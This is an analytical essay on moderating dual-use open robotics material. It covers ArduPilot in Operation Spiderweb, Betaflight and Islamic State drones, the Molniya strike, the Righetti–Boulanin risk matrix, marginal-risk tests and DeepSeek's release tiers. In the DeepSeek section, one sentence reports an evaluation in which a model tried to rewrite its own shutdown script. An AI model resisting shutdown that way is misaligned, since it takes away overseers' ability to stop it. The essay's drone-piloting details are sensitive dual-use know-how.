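# Moderating high-risk open robotics material: who decides what is too dangerous to share, and how the decision is contested

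## What open robotics is and why some want it moderated

Janes reported that Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with small drones on 1 June 2025 in Operation Spiderweb, and that President Volodymyr Zelensky put the number of drones at 117. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reported that the drones flew with ArduPilot, a free autopilot program that is nearly twenty years old and used by hobbyists.

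ArduPilot is part of open robotics, the papers, software, datasets, trained models and hardware designs that anyone may obtain and reuse. Researchers and companies have published such material for decades with few limits on who may obtain it or how they may use it. Some researchers now argue that the field should restrict the most dangerous material. Robotics has not agreed on how to identify that material, who should decide, or how an author could contest a decision.

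### What roboticists share

When a robotics group finishes a project, it usually posts the paper on arXiv, a server where researchers share manuscripts without waiting for a journal, and the code on GitHub, a hosting site where anyone can copy a project and propose changes to it. Much of that code runs on ROS, the Robot Operating System, an open software framework that gives a robot's programs a common way to exchange messages. This lets one laboratory's camera driver send data to another's route planner without either laboratory having to rewrite its code.

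Drones have their own shared flight-control software, which reads the sensors and adjusts the motors many times a second to keep the aircraft stable and on course. The most relevant open examples here are ArduPilot and Betaflight. Groups also release trained models, so that others can run or adapt a robot's learned skills without collecting the training data again. Some publish hardware designs as drawings, parts lists and 3D-printing files.

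All this saves newcomers a great deal of work and lets other people check results. Robot experiments are hard to repeat because the outcome depends on the particular machine and its settings, and a second laboratory with only the paper may never find out why its own robot fails. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society (RAS), the field's main professional body, held a session on this problem at its flagship conference in June 2026. The society's programme, *RAS Events at ICRA 2026*, also lists Nav2, the navigation software for ROS, as a finalist for an innovation and entrepreneurship award, so the benefit is commercial as well as academic.

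The two people who have argued most fully for moderation accept all of this. Ludovic Righetti is a roboticist at New York University, and Vincent Boulanin directs a research programme at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In their IEEE Spectrum opinion piece, *Navigating the Dual-Use Dilemma*, they wrote that arXiv, GitHub, ROS and the Open Dynamic Robot Initiative should without doubt stay open, and that losing them would be "devastating to the robotics field".

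### Two meanings of dual use

Their worry is dual use, a term with a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, used in arms control and export law, a technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses. The European Defence Agency uses this sense, and its *Dual-use research* counts automation among the generic technologies that are dual-use by nature. In the broad sense, a work is dual-use if its intended purpose is good or harmless but it could also be used for harm that its makers did not intend. Righetti and Boulanin adopt the broad sense, which covers crime, terrorism and surveillance as well as war.

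The two senses of "dual-use" can give different answers about the same case. A school shooter arming a hobby drone is a problem in the broad sense but not the narrow one, since nothing about it is military. Operation Spiderweb put ArduPilot, which is civilian software, to military use, so ArduPilot is clearly dual-use in the narrow sense. Whether the operation was also a *misuse* depends on one's view of an invaded country destroying its invader's bombers. Righetti and Boulanin leave room for either view. They write that military use is not necessarily misuse, and they grant that open technology has arguably empowered Ukrainians defending their country. No one could apply a rule against "misuse" without first taking a position on this question.

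Neither sense of "dual-use" is enough for a journal or a website to decide what to hold back, because nearly every result in navigation, perception or control has some conceivable military or criminal use. CESAER, an association of European universities of science and technology, makes a similar complaint about research policy. Its *A dual-use research & innovation framework for Europe* (2026) argues that a yes-or-no test suits export law, but that research governance should depend on how relevant a technology is to defence, since all advanced technology in strategic fields has some relevance. The League of European Research Universities wants the European Commission to clarify urgently what "research with dual-use potential" means, according to ERA Portal Austria's summary, *LERU requests safeguards for dual-use research in FP10* (2026). Any workable scheme therefore has to identify a smaller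 class of high-risk material whose misuse someone judges both likely enough and harmful enough to justify a restriction.

### The case that robotics lacks rules

*Is Open Robotics Innovation a Threat to International Peace and Security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2025) is the fullest attempt to say how the field might do so. RAS's magazine, *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine*, published it on 15 December 2025, and the full text appeared on arXiv the following month (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026). Its central claim is that robotics "offers no specific regulation and little guidance" on how to publish responsibly.

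Those who want open robotics moderated argue mainly by comparison with other fields. States closely regulate who may do nuclear and biological research, where they may do it, and whether they may publish it. Biologists have also added their own checks. bioRxiv and medRxiv, the preprint servers for biology and the health sciences, screen submissions for material that could endanger health or security. Robotics papers on arXiv, they say, go through no comparable check. Roboticists have no incentive to assess the risks before uploading code to GitHub, and most engineering degrees never cover the subject.

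Even without regulation specific to the field, export-control law already covers some robotics work. Righetti and Boulanin say roboticists need guidance partly because many will at some point have to judge whether the law covers their work. They add that advice written for other fields, including generative AI, transfers only partly to machines that move through the world and make decisions. Their third reason is that robotics is easy to misuse. Few actors besides states can make a nuclear or biological weapon, but any motivated person can assemble a crude mobile weapon from open designs, open software and shop-bought parts.

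Righetti and Boulanin, writing in IEEE Spectrum, conclude that open robotics is probably more likely to lead to harm than nuclear or biological research because it is easy to misuse. They may well be right about likelihood, but the worst case in biology is far worse than an armed hobby drone, and that worst case is a large part of why biology's rules are so strict. Their own method of rating risk combines likelihood with severity, so the comparison does not show that robotics needs equally strict controls, and they do not ask for them.

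The ease of misuse also complicates the case for restriction. If hobby shops sell the parts and the software has been copied for years, closing one more repository may change little. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do. A general comparison with nuclear physics doesn't establish the marginal risk of a given program.

### The four proposals

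Education is the first of the roadmap's four parts, and moderation is the third. Righetti and Boulanin want core robotics courses to teach dual use and security, for instance while a class is designing a robot for a particular job, because students tend to see a separate ethics course as unconnected with engineering. They think universities and individual teachers could start doing this without national or international coordination.

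The paper's next proposal is to create incentives for risk assessment. Funding agencies could require an assessment before funding a project, and professional societies could supply checklists. Journals and conferences could treat a serious assessment as a contribution in its own right, peer-review it, and perhaps require one for high-risk applications. According to the paper, mandatory rules would probably need a consensus that is hard to reach, and awards could be an inexpensive way to begin.

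The fourth part, red lines, means agreeing on uses of robots that the field will not accept. Open Robotics, then the organisation behind ROS, had already joined Boston Dynamics, Unitree and other robot makers in an open letter against weaponizing general-purpose robots, which it announced in *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022). Righetti and Boulanin call such efforts "very narrow in scope". They would like more authors and companies to write end-use restrictions, which are licence terms or policies that forbid certain uses. A breach would then be grounds for cutting off updates or access, or for a lawsuit. They concede that red lines of this kind may be too weak legally to hold violators to account, though a licence has the advantage of applying in every country.

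### What moderation would involve

The moderation proposal takes up a few paragraphs, in tentative language ("one could think of"), and has four components.

1. **Screening.** Someone would check publications before they appear on arXiv or in robotics conferences and journals, and stop those that pose serious risks of harm.
2. **Gating.** Certain code or data in open repositories would go only to people who identify themselves, authenticate that identity through a trusted source, and state the intended end use. Righetti and Boulanin take the model from gene synthesis, where companies that make DNA to order commonly ask for the same things. They add that someone should build open tools for gating, so that small projects can use it too.
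3. **Risk categories.** Professional societies such as RAS and euRobotics, the European robotics association, would rank research and applications as low, medium or high risk or as unacceptable, with stricter measures at each step and no place in mainstream venues for the last.
4. **A register of misuse.** A group would systematically document real cases of dual use and misuse: which technology, where, and for what application. The authors suggest RAS's committee on responsible research for this job.

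The register should probably come first, since without it the people drawing up risk categories would be working from anecdotes and imagination. It is also the only component that restricts nobody. Righetti and Boulanin leave open most of the practical questions about the other three, including who would place a given paper in a category, how certain that person would have to be, who would check whether a stated end use was true, and where a refused author could appeal. In IEEE Spectrum they ask for clear guidelines and community oversight but do not explain how either would work.

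Righetti and Boulanin acknowledge that moderation is "certainly a sensitive topic" and say it would need clear rules so that labs, companies or governments could not use it as a pretext to close their own research. A laboratory might cite safety when it simply does not want rivals to test its code, and a company might do the same to protect a product. Outsiders cannot easily tell such a refusal from a sincere one, because the evidence is in the material held back. Righetti and Boulanin also say that closing research indiscriminately would be "a very damaging response". They prefer to treat openness as a continuum, with partial measures such as removing a few problematic details or releasing a work in stages.

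Their position on regulation is a little uneven. In the abstract, they ask for the field's own guidance "and possibly regulation". In the closing section, they play this down, saying the roadmap calls less for more regulation or paperwork than for "a fundamental cultural shift in research practices". They also see self-restraint as a way to protect open science, which could suffer more from a public backlash or badly designed state rules if roboticists do nothing.

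### What the professional societies have done

RAS acted before the article appeared, at Righetti's prompting. In March 2025 he proposed that the society's governing board replace a dormant committee on human rights and ethics with one that would promote responsible research and monitor misuse. The minutes, IEEE RAS's *RAS Virtual AdCom Meeting* (2026), record a point raised in the discussion that the society should focus on "educating rather than adjudicating the community". The board passed his motion that May, creating the Responsible Research and Innovation in Robotics and Automation Committee. Its mission is to monitor potential dual use or misuse, propose remedies "from research best practices to policy advocacy", and report to the board at least once a year, according to the minutes in IEEE RAS's *RAS AdCom Meeting* (2026). It has no power to reject a paper or restrict a repository.

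Righetti chairs the committee that the article proposes should keep the register. The committee's public page, IEEE RAS's *Responsible Research and Innovation in Robotics and Automation Committee*, lists its mission and the chair's name but no risk categories or register.

The subject also had little place at the society's 2026 conference, ICRA, in Vienna. Of the dozens of titles in ICRA 2026's *Workshops & Tutorials*, one concerns robot ethics and none mentions dual use, misuse or weapons. In Robohub's *Reflections from ICRA 2026* (2026), Ella Scallan wrote that the ethics workshop she attended included talks on assistive exoskeletons, robots that feel pain and the investigation of robot accidents, and that the conference's "overwhelming emphasis" was on capability. Titles and one attendee's report are thin evidence of what people discussed, but ICRA had held a whole workshop on lethal autonomous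 weapons four years earlier. Koditschek, Titus and Hamilton (2023) wrote in *Report on the ICRA’22 Workshop on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that limits on use typically come too late, and that the field must also consider limits on development.

euRobotics, which the article names beside RAS as a body that could draw up risk categories, has gone in a different direction. Its board wrote in December 2025, in euRobotics' *Tallinn Statement*, that Europe should set a global benchmark for "the responsible integration of dual-use technologies". That is dual use in the narrow sense, and as something to pursue. Six months later, euRobotics' *Vienna Statement* (2026) listed defence among the fields where robots are mission-critical, told researchers to accept responsibility for the consequences of their work, and urged companies and developers to open their labs. It has nothing on screening, gating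 or risk levels. A society that wants European defence robots built faster would probably draw the line around "unacceptable" applications somewhere other than where a disarmament researcher would.

Disarmament officials have been more receptive. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) published the opinion piece in its blog series on civilian AI. One of its officers had joined a session on responsible robot models at a robot-learning conference in Seoul in September 2025, and UNODA's *Doing Innovation Responsibly* (2025) describes the event. Direct replies from roboticists are hard to find. *Why I Believe Open Robotics*, an essay on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, argues for openness on general grounds.

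### Who can restrict material

With no common scheme, the power to restrict lies with five kinds of actor, each at a different stage in the life of a work. Authors act first, and can withhold code, cut a detail from a paper or release a work in parts, but they cannot recall copies that other people already have. The maintainers of an open-source project decide which contributions to accept and what people may discuss on its forums. However, an open licence normally lets anyone who disagrees take the code and continue elsewhere.

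Preprint servers, journals and conferences can refuse a paper. RAS has leverage, whatever its committee may do, because its journals receive more than 10,000 submissions a year. Screening them all would be a lot of work. Hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can restrict access to a repository or remove it, even years after release, but they can't remove copies people have already downloaded.

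Only governments can back a restriction with criminal penalties, through export controls. They can also attach restrictions to research they fund. At the 2026 European Robotics Forum, Flavio Fusco of the defence company Leonardo said dual use would become the default starting point in the EU's next research programme (van der Hoeven, 2026, *ERF 2026*). Projects with defence-sensitive elements could then face security classification, with restricted work areas, personal clearances and limits on publication. Smaller companies and universities may struggle to manage these requirements.

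## What has been misused, and how material is ranked by risk

An author, platform or government that restricts a work needs a reason to think it dangerous, and the most obvious evidence is past misuse. The proposed register of misuse doesn't exist yet, so the record consists of news reports, intelligence releases and analysts' reconstructions, mostly from the war in Ukraine. Many of these establish only that a weapon contained an open program. To judge whether restricting the program would have prevented anything, one also has to know what it did in the weapon and what the attackers would have used instead.

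### ArduPilot in Operation Spiderweb

The pilots who attacked Russia's bomber bases in June 2025 were outside Russia, in some cases thousands of kilometres from their drones. According to *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, each drone carried a small computer such as a Raspberry Pi, a webcam and a modem for the Russian mobile network. The pilot watched the webcam picture and sent back steering commands, which ArduPilot turned into motor movements. Because commands sent over a phone network arrive late and sometimes drop out, ArduPilot automatically held the drone's height, heading and orientation until the next command arrived.

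*Walking Into Spiderwebs* (Weaver, 2025) reaches much the same conclusion from the released footage. Weaver, a computer-security researcher who builds cheap autonomous drones, thinks ArduPilot flew the drones to preset waypoints, where operators took over and chose their targets. The drones in the videos moved at about 10 metres a second, although their frames can reach 40, and the Ukrainians spaced out the launches. Both facts are consistent with people flying by hand over a slow link. Weaver found no evidence that the drones were fully autonomous. CSIS thinks image-recognition software, trained on aircraft in a Ukrainian museum, probably helped with the final aim, but concedes that no one has publicly confirmed autonomous strikes.

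ArduPilot made remote piloting over a mobile network practical and cheap. CSIS puts the price of each drone at $600 to $1,000, and Weaver estimates the electronics for a comparable drone would cost about $200.

Ukraine could very likely have bought a closed autopilot or written its own instead of using ArduPilot, perhaps with some delay and a worse result. Autopilots have been around for decades, as an article from the Council on Foreign Relations notes, and Ukraine's security service was capable of complex work. It reportedly planned the operation for more than 18 months, smuggled about 150 drones and 300 explosive charges into Russia, and had unwitting Russian lorry drivers deliver them. CSIS itself credits the success to organisation, reconnaissance and logistics rather than "technological novelty alone". The ArduPilot project has its own rules about weapons, but the service did not need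 to ask anyone for the code because it was already public.

Even the amount of damage is in dispute. TWZ's *What We Know About Ukraine’s Mass Drone Assault On Russian Bombers* quotes the security service's statement that its drones hit 41 aircraft. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* collected estimates from independent analysts, who found between 12 and 23 aircraft damaged or destroyed in satellite images and drone footage. Two US officials told Reuters that up to 20 were hit and around 10 destroyed, according to Kyiv Independent's *Reuters*. The counts differ partly because a drone can hit an aircraft without destroying it and because satellite images miss small damage. Someone filling in a register would still have to choose between figures that differ by more than a factor of three.

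### Betaflight and the Islamic State's drones

Betaflight is used more routinely in the war. Righetti and Boulanin report that Ukrainian manufacturers widely use it in kamikaze drones, which the pilot steers into the target through a video link. The software provides the fast, stable handling that racing pilots and soldiers both want. CFR attributes up to 80 percent of casualties along the front lines to small piloted attack drones and other short-range one-way drones. That figure covers such drones whatever software they run, so it is weak evidence of Betaflight's own share.

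The press report that Righetti and Boulanin cite for Betaflight is about Ukrainian firms making their own flight-control boards. Firms that can do this could maintain a private copy of the program for years, or adapt ArduPilot. If Betaflight had never existed, they would have had to develop or buy something similar. Because the war uses up so many drones, the saving in time and money may have been considerable, though no one seems to have estimated it.

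The Islamic State's use of drones suggests that open software can make a difference. Righetti and Boulanin write that non-state groups like the Islamic State have for almost a decade combined shop-bought drones with open-source ground-control software, such as QGround. This software runs on a laptop or tablet and lets an operator plan a route on a map and follow the aircraft along it. The groups used the combination for attacks and, according to Righetti and Boulanin, to counter no-fly zones.

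A shop-bought drone comes with a control app, which the group could have used instead of the open software for ordinary flying. No-fly zones are different, because some manufacturers have programmed their drones not to fly in certain areas. If those are the zones in question, the open software gave the group something the manufacturer was deliberately withholding, so the closed product would not have been a substitute. An armed group also has fewer engineers than a state and less money to hire them. Still, most of the group's capability came from the drone itself, which anyone could buy.

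### The Molniya strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of civilians being killed by a Russian drone with an autonomous system, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

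Ukrainian officials and forensic investigators described the evidence to the New York Times, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists it. The drone carried a camera but no antenna for contacting an operator. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found that the drones contained the Jetson Orin, a computer costing a few hundred dollars that Nvidia designed for robots and machine vision. The one in the drone that hit the city was unencrypted, so the investigators could read the terrain images it used to stay on course and the code listing the kinds of object it was to attack. They believe that an operator sent the drone towards the gas station and that its software then picked the final target, probably propane tanks. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) describes how the drone hit a building on the way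 and exploded near people sheltering there.

None of these accounts identifies any open-source program, and no investigator has publicly named one. The module may well have contained open code, since a developer writing vision software for a Jetson would normally start from open libraries. Everyone agrees on the commercial hardware, which Nvidia confirmed from photographs.

The Russian developers had alternatives for much of the rest. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation of Russia's long-range autonomous weapons, points out that matching camera images to stored pictures of the ground was a standard way to steer Tomahawk cruise missiles in the 1980s. It also found Russian researchers' own patents on recognising military equipment and guiding aircraft. Russian drone makers don't depend on open systems either. The reconnaissance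 version of the Molniya carries a Chinese mini PC running a licensed copy of Windows 11, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence* (2025).

Export restrictions have not kept the Nvidia module out of Russian weapons, though it might seem a better thing to restrict than code. Nvidia told the Times that it does not sell the part in Russia, that resellers offer it widely and that it cannot track each device. Ukrainian intelligence found another Jetson in a Russian cruise missile, with markings showing that it was made in March 2025, long after Western export restrictions began. DroneXL counts four families of Russian weapons with the same board, and Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) was still reporting on them in late November. The module gets through even though someone has to carry it across a border. A code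 file doesn't have to be shipped, so there is little reason to expect a login page to do better against the same buyer.

### Military use and misuse

Most people would readily call the Molniya strike a misuse of a robotics computer, but it is harder to say which feature of the strike makes it one. If it is that software chose the target, Ukraine is open to the same charge, because its forces are testing target-selecting drones in occupied Crimea, as its former defence minister has said and Meduza reports. If it is the civilian deaths, using the same drone against an ammunition depot would have been acceptable. If it is that Russia is the invader, the judgement depends on the user's cause, which nobody can determine from a repository.

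Amanda Brock heads OpenUK, which promotes open technology in Britain. Interviewed after Spiderweb for *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare* (Hamill, 2025), she treated the operation as an act of war against planes that Russia would have used to kill Ukrainians, and added that ArduPilot "could equally be used by Russia". In her view, open-source licences do not distinguish between users, and lawmakers should make that judgement. She compared stopping people from using open source because of drone attacks to banning knives after a stabbing.

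The knife comparison suits ArduPilot, which hobbyists, surveyors and delivery services use every day. It is less apt for narrower work, such as software that steers forty small aircraft onto one point at the same moment, which has civilian uses too but which far fewer people would miss. The test is how much of the likely use is harmless, and Brock's comparison assumes that nearly all of it is.

Righetti and Boulanin give two further examples where people are likely to disagree about what counts as misuse. ROS now has a military branch, ROS-M, for developing military robots, and both the US and the Chinese military reportedly use Llama, the language model that Meta published. An American officer and a Chinese officer would probably each consider the other's use of Llama a misuse. A register could avoid much of this disagreement by recording the component, the user and the target, and letting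 readers judge whether the use was wrong. A risk rating can't avoid it, because it has to include a figure for harm, and whoever fills it in must decide whether burning bombers count as harm.

### How Righetti and Boulanin rate a work

Righetti and Boulanin's method comes from ordinary risk management. An assessor asks what could go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. They think the first question is fairly easy in robotics, since the general scenarios are well known. Likelihood is harder to assess, and they break it down into several factors.

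The risk posed by robotics material depends partly on the nature and maturity of the work. Swarming, in which many robots coordinate their movements, offers more to an attacker than surgical robotics does. A theoretical paper is less "misuse ready" than a finished software package, because someone would still have to build what it describes. Risk also depends on how the material is shared. Anyone can take and alter the code in an open repository, while a precompiled library with a limited interface gives a user much less to change, and a paper behind a paywall reaches fewer people. An attacker needs more skill to use work written for other researchers than to use a product for the general public, and even an expert may find open code useless if nobody tested or documented it.

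Severity depends on who or what the misuse would affect, whether the harm would be isolated and local or recurring and large-scale, and whether it would be direct or indirect. On these grounds, Righetti and Boulanin rank drone flight-control software as riskier than an open surgical robot. An attacker could use the flight software with little change, and the harm could spread further because the software moves an aircraft.

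The factors are sensible, but good documentation, thorough testing and an open repository all raise the likelihood score, even though they also let a second laboratory reproduce a result. A group could therefore lower its rating by documenting its code badly.

Ratings for the skill factor also go out of date quickly. In the same interview, Hamill quotes Brock on "vibe coding", in which people describe a program in ordinary language and an AI system writes it. If a rating assumed that turning a published method into a working drone took a year of engineering, it would need revising once such tools could do most of that work. Righetti and Boulanin expect a similar effect from general-purpose robot models, which work across many robot bodies and sensors and so leave less engineering for a misuser to do.

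### The matrix on three examples

Righetti and Boulanin offer an example of a risk matrix that turns these judgements into a rating. The assessor scores likelihood and severity from 1 (low) to 3 (high) each and multiplies the two scores, so the result can only be 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 9. Each cell of the matrix has a label, and the caption groups the scores into bands and gives the action required for each.

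A theory paper on swarming might score 1 for likelihood, because a reader would have to write and test all the software, and 3 for severity, because a working armed swarm could do great harm. A finished and documented swarming package might score 2 for likelihood and the same for severity as the paper. The control code for a surgical robot might score 1 for likelihood and 2 for severity, because a tampered robot could badly injure a patient but not a crowd. These scores are illustrative, and another assessor might choose differently.

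| Work | Likelihood × severity | Score | Label in the matrix | Label from the caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory paper on swarming | 1 × 3 | 3 | Medium | Low |
| Finished swarming package | 2 × 3 | 6 | High | Medium or High |
| Surgical-robot code | 1 × 2 | 2 | Low | Low |

Only the surgical code has a settled rating. The caption's bands are 1–3 for low risk, 4–6 for medium and 6–9 for high. A score of 3 is medium in the matrix but low in the caption, and a score of 6 is high in the matrix but both medium and high in the caption. These two scores fill four of the nine cells. This looks like a mistake in the caption, and bands of 1–2, 3–4 and 6–9 would match every cell.

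The slip is harmless in a magazine article that offers the figure as an example, but it would matter a great deal in a rulebook. "Low" means that a work "may require no action or basic control measures", while "medium" means that someone must put risk-reduction measures in place. A researcher could cite the caption to justify publishing the swarming paper, a conference chair could cite the matrix to justify holding it back, and both would be applying the same rule correctly.

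Even with the caption corrected, the matrix can misorder risks because it multiplies ranks rather than quantities. Suppose that low, medium and high likelihood mean a 1, 10 and 50 percent chance of an attack, and that low, medium and high severity mean 1, 10 and 1,000 deaths. The expected number of deaths is then 0.01 × 1,000, or 10, for a work with low likelihood and high severity, and 0.1 × 10, or 1, for a work rated medium on both. Yet the matrix gives the first a 3 and the second a 4. These numbers are invented, but they show how the matrix can underrate rare and very large harms, which are what people fear from weapons research.

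The scoring is also coarse. With severity at 3, the only possible scores are 3, 6 and 9, so two assessors who differ by one step on the likelihood of misuse can choose different categories. Someone who thought a competent student could implement the swarming paper in a month might well rate its likelihood of misuse at 2, which would raise its label from medium to high. Righetti and Boulanin accept that rating involves subjective judgement. They recommend deliberation among people with different views, including those whom misuse might hurt, and enough transparency for outsiders to see how a conclusion was reached.

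They also say that assessors should weigh risk against benefits to science, innovation and society, but the matrix has no place for benefits. Based on Spiderweb alone, an assessor could easily give ArduPilot 3 for likelihood and 3 for severity, which gives the maximum score of 9. According to the caption, that score calls for "action to drastically reduce or avoid risk altogether", even though a large civilian community relies on the program.

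### What the four tiers would require

Righetti and Boulanin attach different requirements to their four tiers. Low-risk work would need no screening or gating, medium-risk work would face partial requirements for both, and high-risk work might need further measures. They do not define "partial". For the swarming package, it might mean that users have to give a name and an institution before downloading, or only that a reviewer reads the documentation first. An earlier part of the article lists options for the high tier. Authors could cut details, release in stages, publish a version with reduced functions, build in technical safeguards such as geofencing, which stops a drone from flying outside set boundaries, or alert a government to the risk.

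Some of these measures work poorly once the source code is public. Anyone who can edit a flight-control program can delete its geofence. Reduced functionality works better because the user has to write the missing part. But leaving the target-assignment module out of the swarming package would hinder a hobbyist much more than it would an army.

No score on the matrix can place a work in the "unacceptable" tier, which mainstream venues would turn away. The matrix produces only the labels low, medium and high, and even a 9 is high. The societies would have to define the unacceptable tier by some other test, presumably by naming applications that the field rejects outright. The tier would then depend less on measurement than on a red line of the kind the roadmap treats separately, and the societies would again face all the disagreements about military use.

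### Biosafety levels and the AI companies' tiers

Righetti and Boulanin point to two precedents from outside robotics, the biosafety levels used in life-science laboratories and the risk levels that AI companies have modelled on them. Biosafety level 1 covers microbes not known to make healthy adults ill, while level 4 covers agents that are often fatal and usually have no vaccine or treatment. Each level requires specific equipment and procedures, up to sealed suits and separate air supplies.

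This system is easier to run than a robotics version would be, for two reasons. First, biologists can measure much of what decides a microbe's level, such as how it spreads and how often it kills, and can list the organisms at each level, whereas the danger of a navigation program depends mostly on what its user intends. Second, biosafety levels cover how a laboratory must contain a sample, not whether it may publish a paper on it. Containment works because the sample stays in the building, but code in a public repository can't be confined that way.

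AI companies have had to face that second difference. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download and run most of its models, published a policy on when it will go on doing so. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes three tiers, which depend on comparison with other companies' models:

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for public download |
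|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest model that anyone can already download | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against the company's red lines, mitigation, testing without safety filters, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Committee approval, and an analysis showing a documented margin of safety below the red lines |

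DeepSeek grades each risk area separately, because a model that is mediocre overall could still lead in one dangerous skill. The robotics matrix could do the same, since a single score would not show that a robot-control package might be harmless on the ground but worrying in the air.

The company also tests a model without the filters it runs on its own servers, because the download does not include them. ChinaTechNews reported that in an outside evaluation a week earlier, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's filters and 12 percent of the time with them. The equivalent in robotics would be to rate a drone program by how it would behave with its geofence removed.

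Neither the tiers nor the tests would catch much of what worries Righetti and Boulanin. *The Open-Source AI Revolution Is Starting to Hit a Wall* (Dellinger, 2026) lists the four risk areas as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control over an AI system. Robots and drones are not among them. A model that was exceptionally good at guiding a small aircraft to a fuel tank, but ordinary at everything else, could be rated L1 in all four areas and released under the standard procedure. Robotics would need its own list of risk areas. Swarming, navigation without satellite signals and automatic target recognition would be natural candidates, given the cases from Ukraine.

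The policy also relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek does not commit to publishing its full safety-margin analyses, so outsiders will find it hard to check a borderline decision. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, has a more basic doubt about whether such promises will hold, because companies write them for themselves and safety may conflict with commercial interests.

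### Marginal risk as a rival test

DeepSeek's lowest tier rests on a different question from the one in the matrix. The matrix rates how dangerous a work is. The company asks whether a release would give people anything they can't already download. That is a test of marginal risk, and it can be written as a small formula. If *p₁* is the chance of some harm with the release, *p₀* the chance without it, and *s* the severity, then

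marginal risk = (*p₁* − *p₀*) × *s*.

Suppose the chance that an armed group will mount a drone swarm attack in the next five years is 10 percent if a laboratory publishes its swarming package. If three similar packages are already online, the chance without this one might be 9.5 percent, so the release adds half a percentage point. If the package is the first that works out of the box, the chance without it might be 2 percent, so the release adds eight points. Both situations score 6 on the matrix. Under the marginal test, the release adds sixteen times as much risk in the second situation as in the first, which could decide whether gating the package is worth the trouble.

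For Spiderweb, *p₀* was probably close to *p₁*, because a determined state agency had other ways to fly a drone. The same is probably true of Betaflight, though the cost is less certain. Of these cases, the Islamic State's ground-control software is the most likely to show a real gap between *p₀* and *p₁*. The formula cannot be applied to the Molniya until someone identifies an open release.

The answer also depends on who the user is. According to a United Nations report, some states have already tested or fielded swarming systems, so a published package may add almost nothing to what they can do. It could add more for a militia with two programmers. In *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute in November 2026, Lopez Conte (2026) warned of the growing risk that open-source AI will spread among malicious non-state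 actors. In robotics, restriction has the best chance of making a difference with these users, and evidence from a war between two states may understate the effect of restriction on them.

Critics of the marginal test make a good point that small risks add up. Under a rule that allows any release adding less than one percentage point to the chance of an attack, twenty releases could each add half a point and together add ten. A comparison with the best available model has the same weakness, because each careless release by one company raises the baseline for all the others. DeepSeek partly guards against this with fixed red lines for its upper tiers. But a model that trails the strongest open model gets the standard treatment, however capable that model has become.

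The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, which is about advanced AI models, would instead put the burden of proof on developers. It argues that they should open a model only when credible evidence shows that its risks can be mitigated, and that precedent is no basis for openness. Under that standard, the existence of similar software would not justify a release. Applied to ordinary robotics, though, the standard would stop much harmless work. Few developers could prove that nobody will misuse their route planner, and withholding it protects no one if three equivalent programs are already available.

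For most robotics code, the marginal test seems the better guide, provided that someone also tracks the cumulative risk. But *p₀* describes a counterfactual that nobody can observe, and no formula can fix that weakness. Authors who want to publish will tend to believe that somebody else was about to publish the same thing, while cautious screeners will tend to believe that nobody was.

Deciding when to rate material is just as hard. After Spiderweb, ArduPilot co-founder Chris Anderson commented that the program had started in his basement 18 years before, 404 Media reported. Another co-founder, Jason Short, wrote, "Not in a million years would I have predicted this outcome." A screener at the start would reasonably have rated the project low, because it was immature and meant for hobbyists. A screener today would rate it high, but the code long ago spread to people whom no restriction could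 reach. NIIET, a Russian electronics manufacturer, describes a flight-controller platform that uses Russian components and a different operating system but keeps "the familiar interface of the original ArduPilot project". It puts annual demand for such products at several million units.

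## Authors and project maintainers who restrict their own work

Authors can restrict material more effectively before publication than anyone can afterward, because nobody else has a copy yet. In August 2023, the developers of Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich and Intel Labs, reported that it had beaten human champions and described how it worked, but kept the full source code private to prevent misuse. Other groups have since built comparable drones without that code.

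### How Swift flies

In first-person-view racing, a pilot steers a drone through a series of gates while wearing a headset that shows live video from the drone. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) raced their autonomous drone, Swift, against three human champions over three laps of a seven-gate track. Swift won 15 of the 25 races, and its best time of 17.465 seconds was about half a second faster than any human's. It lost the other ten, four by hitting the other drone, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower.

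Swift continuously estimates its position from its camera and motion sensors, but the estimate drifts. A neural network finds the corners of the gates in the camera picture, and a filter uses them with a map of the track to correct the drift. A second, much smaller network uses the corrected estimate to calculate how much thrust to apply and how fast to rotate. Betaflight, the open flight-control program that Ukrainian drone makers also use, turns those values into motor commands.

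The developers trained the small network by trial and error in a simulator, rewarding it for approaching the next gate and keeping that gate in view, and penalising it for crashing. This took 50 minutes on one workstation. A network trained only in simulation flies badly on a real drone, because real air and cameras differ from simulated ones. So the developers flew the drone for about 50 seconds while motion-capture cameras measured its true position, built statistical models of the errors, and continued the training with those errors added to the simulator. In simulated tests under realistic conditions, none of three rival methods finished a lap. The rivals improved when given the same error models, but only the developers' system, Swift, completed the track reliably.

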